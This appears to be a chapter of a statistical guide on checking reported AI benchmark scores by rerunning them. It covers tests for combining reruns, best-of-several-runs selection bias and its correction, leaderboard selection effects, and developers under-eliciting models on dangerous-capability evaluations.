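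The next table gives the p-values for three invented sets of ten reruns.

| Ten reruns | Smallest p-value after Holm | Combined z | Chi-square | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine are 1 standard error below the report, one is 1 above | 1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Five are 1.6 below, five are 1.6 above | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 1 |
| One is 4 below, four are 0.5 below, five are 0.5 above | 0.0006 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1 |

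Different tests are good at detecting different problems, so an evaluator should choose the test beforehand, based on which problem matters most. Running all the tests and reporting only the smallest p-value would bring back the false alarms that the correction was meant to prevent.

The combined z and the chi-square test also depend on correct standard errors. If an evaluator uses the simple formula when only half of the variance lies within items, the squared z values for ten sound reruns will add up to about 5 instead of 10, and the chi-square test will miss real scatter.

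All three tests assume that each rerun checks a different reported score. If ten laboratories check the same score, they all compare their results with the same run, which may have been lucky or unlucky. The developer's run is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven runs, and at least nine of the ten reruns fall on the same side of it 36% of the time. The evaluator should average the ten reruns and compare that average with the reported score once.

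### Three ways to combine benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues tested whether compressed models had got worse, and needed a single decision from six benchmarks. They started from the one-sided McNemar test, which compares the number of items a model gets wrong only after compression with the number it gets right only after compression, and combined the benchmarks in three ways.

The pooled test adds up the losses and gains from all the benchmarks and tests the totals. Every item counts equally, so how the items are divided into benchmarks doesn't affect the result. However, a large benchmark with no real change can hide a loss on a small one.

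The max drop test takes the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss, then simulates coin tosses for all six benchmarks to estimate how often the worst of them would look at least that bad by chance.

Fisher's method multiplies the separate p-values and tests whether the product is surprisingly small. (In practice it takes −2 times the sum of their logarithms, which follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom per benchmark.)

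In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test had the most power when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the max drop test had the most when only one did. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. Splitting or merging benchmarks can change the results of the max drop test and Fisher's method, but not those of the pooled test.

The methods gave conflicting results for a version of Llama-3.1 8B with 8-bit weights. It lost 577 items and gained 549, and the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the max drop and Fisher p-values were both about 0.01. On the science questions of GPQA, the model lost 17 items and gained only 4, but a net gain of 25 on the much larger MMLU-Pro helped hide this in the total.

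Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three tests is significant. At the 5% level, this rule can have a false alarm rate of up to 15%, although the rate in their simulations was lower. An evaluator who wants to guarantee a rate of at most 5% can use a threshold of 0.05/3 for each test, and the 8-bit model would still fail. But Kübler and colleagues tested 13 compressed versions. If Holm's correction covers all of them, six versions with clearer losses come before the 8-bit model, which then faces a threshold of 0.007, and the evidence against it is no longer significant.

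### The best of five runs

The tests so far assume that the developer didn't choose which run to report based on its score. Suppose instead that it made five runs and published the highest score. That run probably had good luck, whereas the luck in a rerun averages zero, so the rerun will tend to score lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The median noise measured on coding agents is 1.5 points per run. At that level, a single rerun with the same model and setup will score about 1.7 points lower on average than the best of five.

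| Runs the developer chose from | Average drop in an honest rerun | Chance that the rerun scores lower | Chance that a 5% test flags the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 67% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 83% | 9% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% | 14% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 95% | 21% |

A single rerun will therefore usually miss this kind of selection, but a set of reruns is much more likely to detect it. If a developer reports the best of five on each of ten benchmarks, the combined z will be significant about 77% of the time.

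Reporting the best of several runs inflates the score more when scores vary more between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 full runs of one setup on LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of tool use graded by another model. The scores averaged 69.4% but ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Their standard deviation was 5.4 points, so the best of five runs would be about 6 points too high.

Selection can inflate a reported result even when nobody deliberately picks a winner, because people notice striking results more than dull ones. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a comparison in which one agent setup led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because of a 0.300 lead on a single task. After three new runs of each setup, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task was zero.

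### Correcting for selection

If the developer publishes all five scores, the evaluator should use their average, which has no selection bias. If the developer discloses only the best score and the number of runs, the evaluator can subtract the amount by which the best of that many runs is expected to exceed the average. If the reported 33.0% was the best of five runs and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the corrected score is 31.3%. A single rerun should then fall between 27.7% and 34.8% about 95% of the time. The corrected score is less precise than the average of all five, with a standard error of 1.0 points instead of 0.7.

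This subtraction is too large if the developer chose among different prompts or model versions, because the one with the highest score may really be better. Suppose the true scores of five versions have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each run adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will be only about 1.0 points too high on average.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for developers who search through many prompts or programs. The method fixes the shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splits a set of items that the search did not use, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It gives valid confidence intervals but requires the whole shortlist.

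If the developer doesn't disclose how many runs it made or how it chose which to report, no statistical test can correct for that choice. A reported 33.0% could come from a single run of a model that averages 33.0%, the best of five runs of one that averages 31.3%, or the best of twenty runs of one that averages 30.2%. Rerunning the model many times would show its current average, but if that were 30.2%, the evaluator still could not tell whether the developer had selected its best run or used a slightly different setup.

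Leaderboards select in a similar way, since the top model tends to be both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly resampled the test items and reranked the models to estimate how much this inflates the top score. The estimate was 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models, and ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. In 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

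Their estimate includes luck in which items the test contains, and a rerun on the same items keeps that luck, so the score should fall by less than 0.9 points. Still, an evaluator who reruns only record-breaking scores should expect them to drop on average, even if every developer ran the evaluation once and reported the result.

### Evidence of selective reporting

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions there in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4.

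To measure how much a developer could gain from selection, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. These results show that selection can raise a ranking, but the researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they do not know how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

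*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no clear evidence of a wider pattern. It compared estimates of models' abilities from benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from benchmarks that they had not. Models looked slightly better on the reported ones, by about a sixth of a year's progress, but the p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37. However, this comparison would probably not detect a bias of one or two points per score.

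Outsiders can rarely check a reported score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5%, a threshold that doesn't account for chance variation. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed for a rerun, such as the temperature.

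### When a low score is the convenient one

In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, a developer may prefer a low score. Reporting the lowest of five runs biases the reported score downward rather than upward, so a single independent rerun will tend to score higher.

The effect can be severe on tiny tests. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of attempts at a cyber range. It has an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but a developer who runs five batches of ten has a 43% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes. If the developer reports only that batch, readers will calculate an upper bound of 26% on the success rate. If they knew it was the lowest of five batches, the bound would be 37%. They could estimate the rate much better with the results of all 50 attempts.

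A developer can also get a low score through weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to bring out what the model can do. It might use a poor prompt, leave out useful tools or set a tight token limit. The low score then comes from the setup rather than bad luck, so there is no regression to the mean. A rerun with the same setup will reproduce the score and confirm the report, even if the model is far more capable. To find the problem, the evaluator has to change the setup. When ARC Prize switched harnesses, for example, GPT-6 Astra's score at low reasoning effort rose from 17.5% to 98.0%.

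The scoring rule can have the same effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that the grading software could read only two of Gemma-4's answers to a set of 1,000 cybersecurity questions, and both were correct. The score was 100% if unreadable answers were left out and 0.2% if they counted as wrong, and neither is a good measure of what the model knows.

### What a pattern can show about intent

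The size of the discrepancies can help narrow down the cause. If a developer always reports its best run, the drops should be fairly small, and larger on noisier tests. When the standard deviation is 1.5 points, even the best of 100 runs is on average only 3.8 points too high. A 10-point drop on such a test almost certainly has another cause.

That cause is often innocent. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that changing the grader moved scores on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by 16.9 points and reversed the order of two models. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a rerun of published results in which one mismatch came from a technical fault. The official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, which were scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores.

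If nearly all of a developer's scores fall in the rerun, the evaluator's setup may be at fault, for instance because its time limit is too short. The evaluator can check by running other developers' models through the same setup. If their scores fall too, the setup is the more likely cause. If only the first developer's scores fall, the evaluator has more reason to suspect selection or an undisclosed setting, but still cannot tell whether the choice was deliberate or careless. Engineers who look for bugs only after a bad run will report inflated scores without meaning to deceive anyone.

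Evidence of intent has to come from people or records, such as a dated log of every run. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A rerun of the released model could have shown that the published scores were too high, but not that the team had chosen to report them that way.
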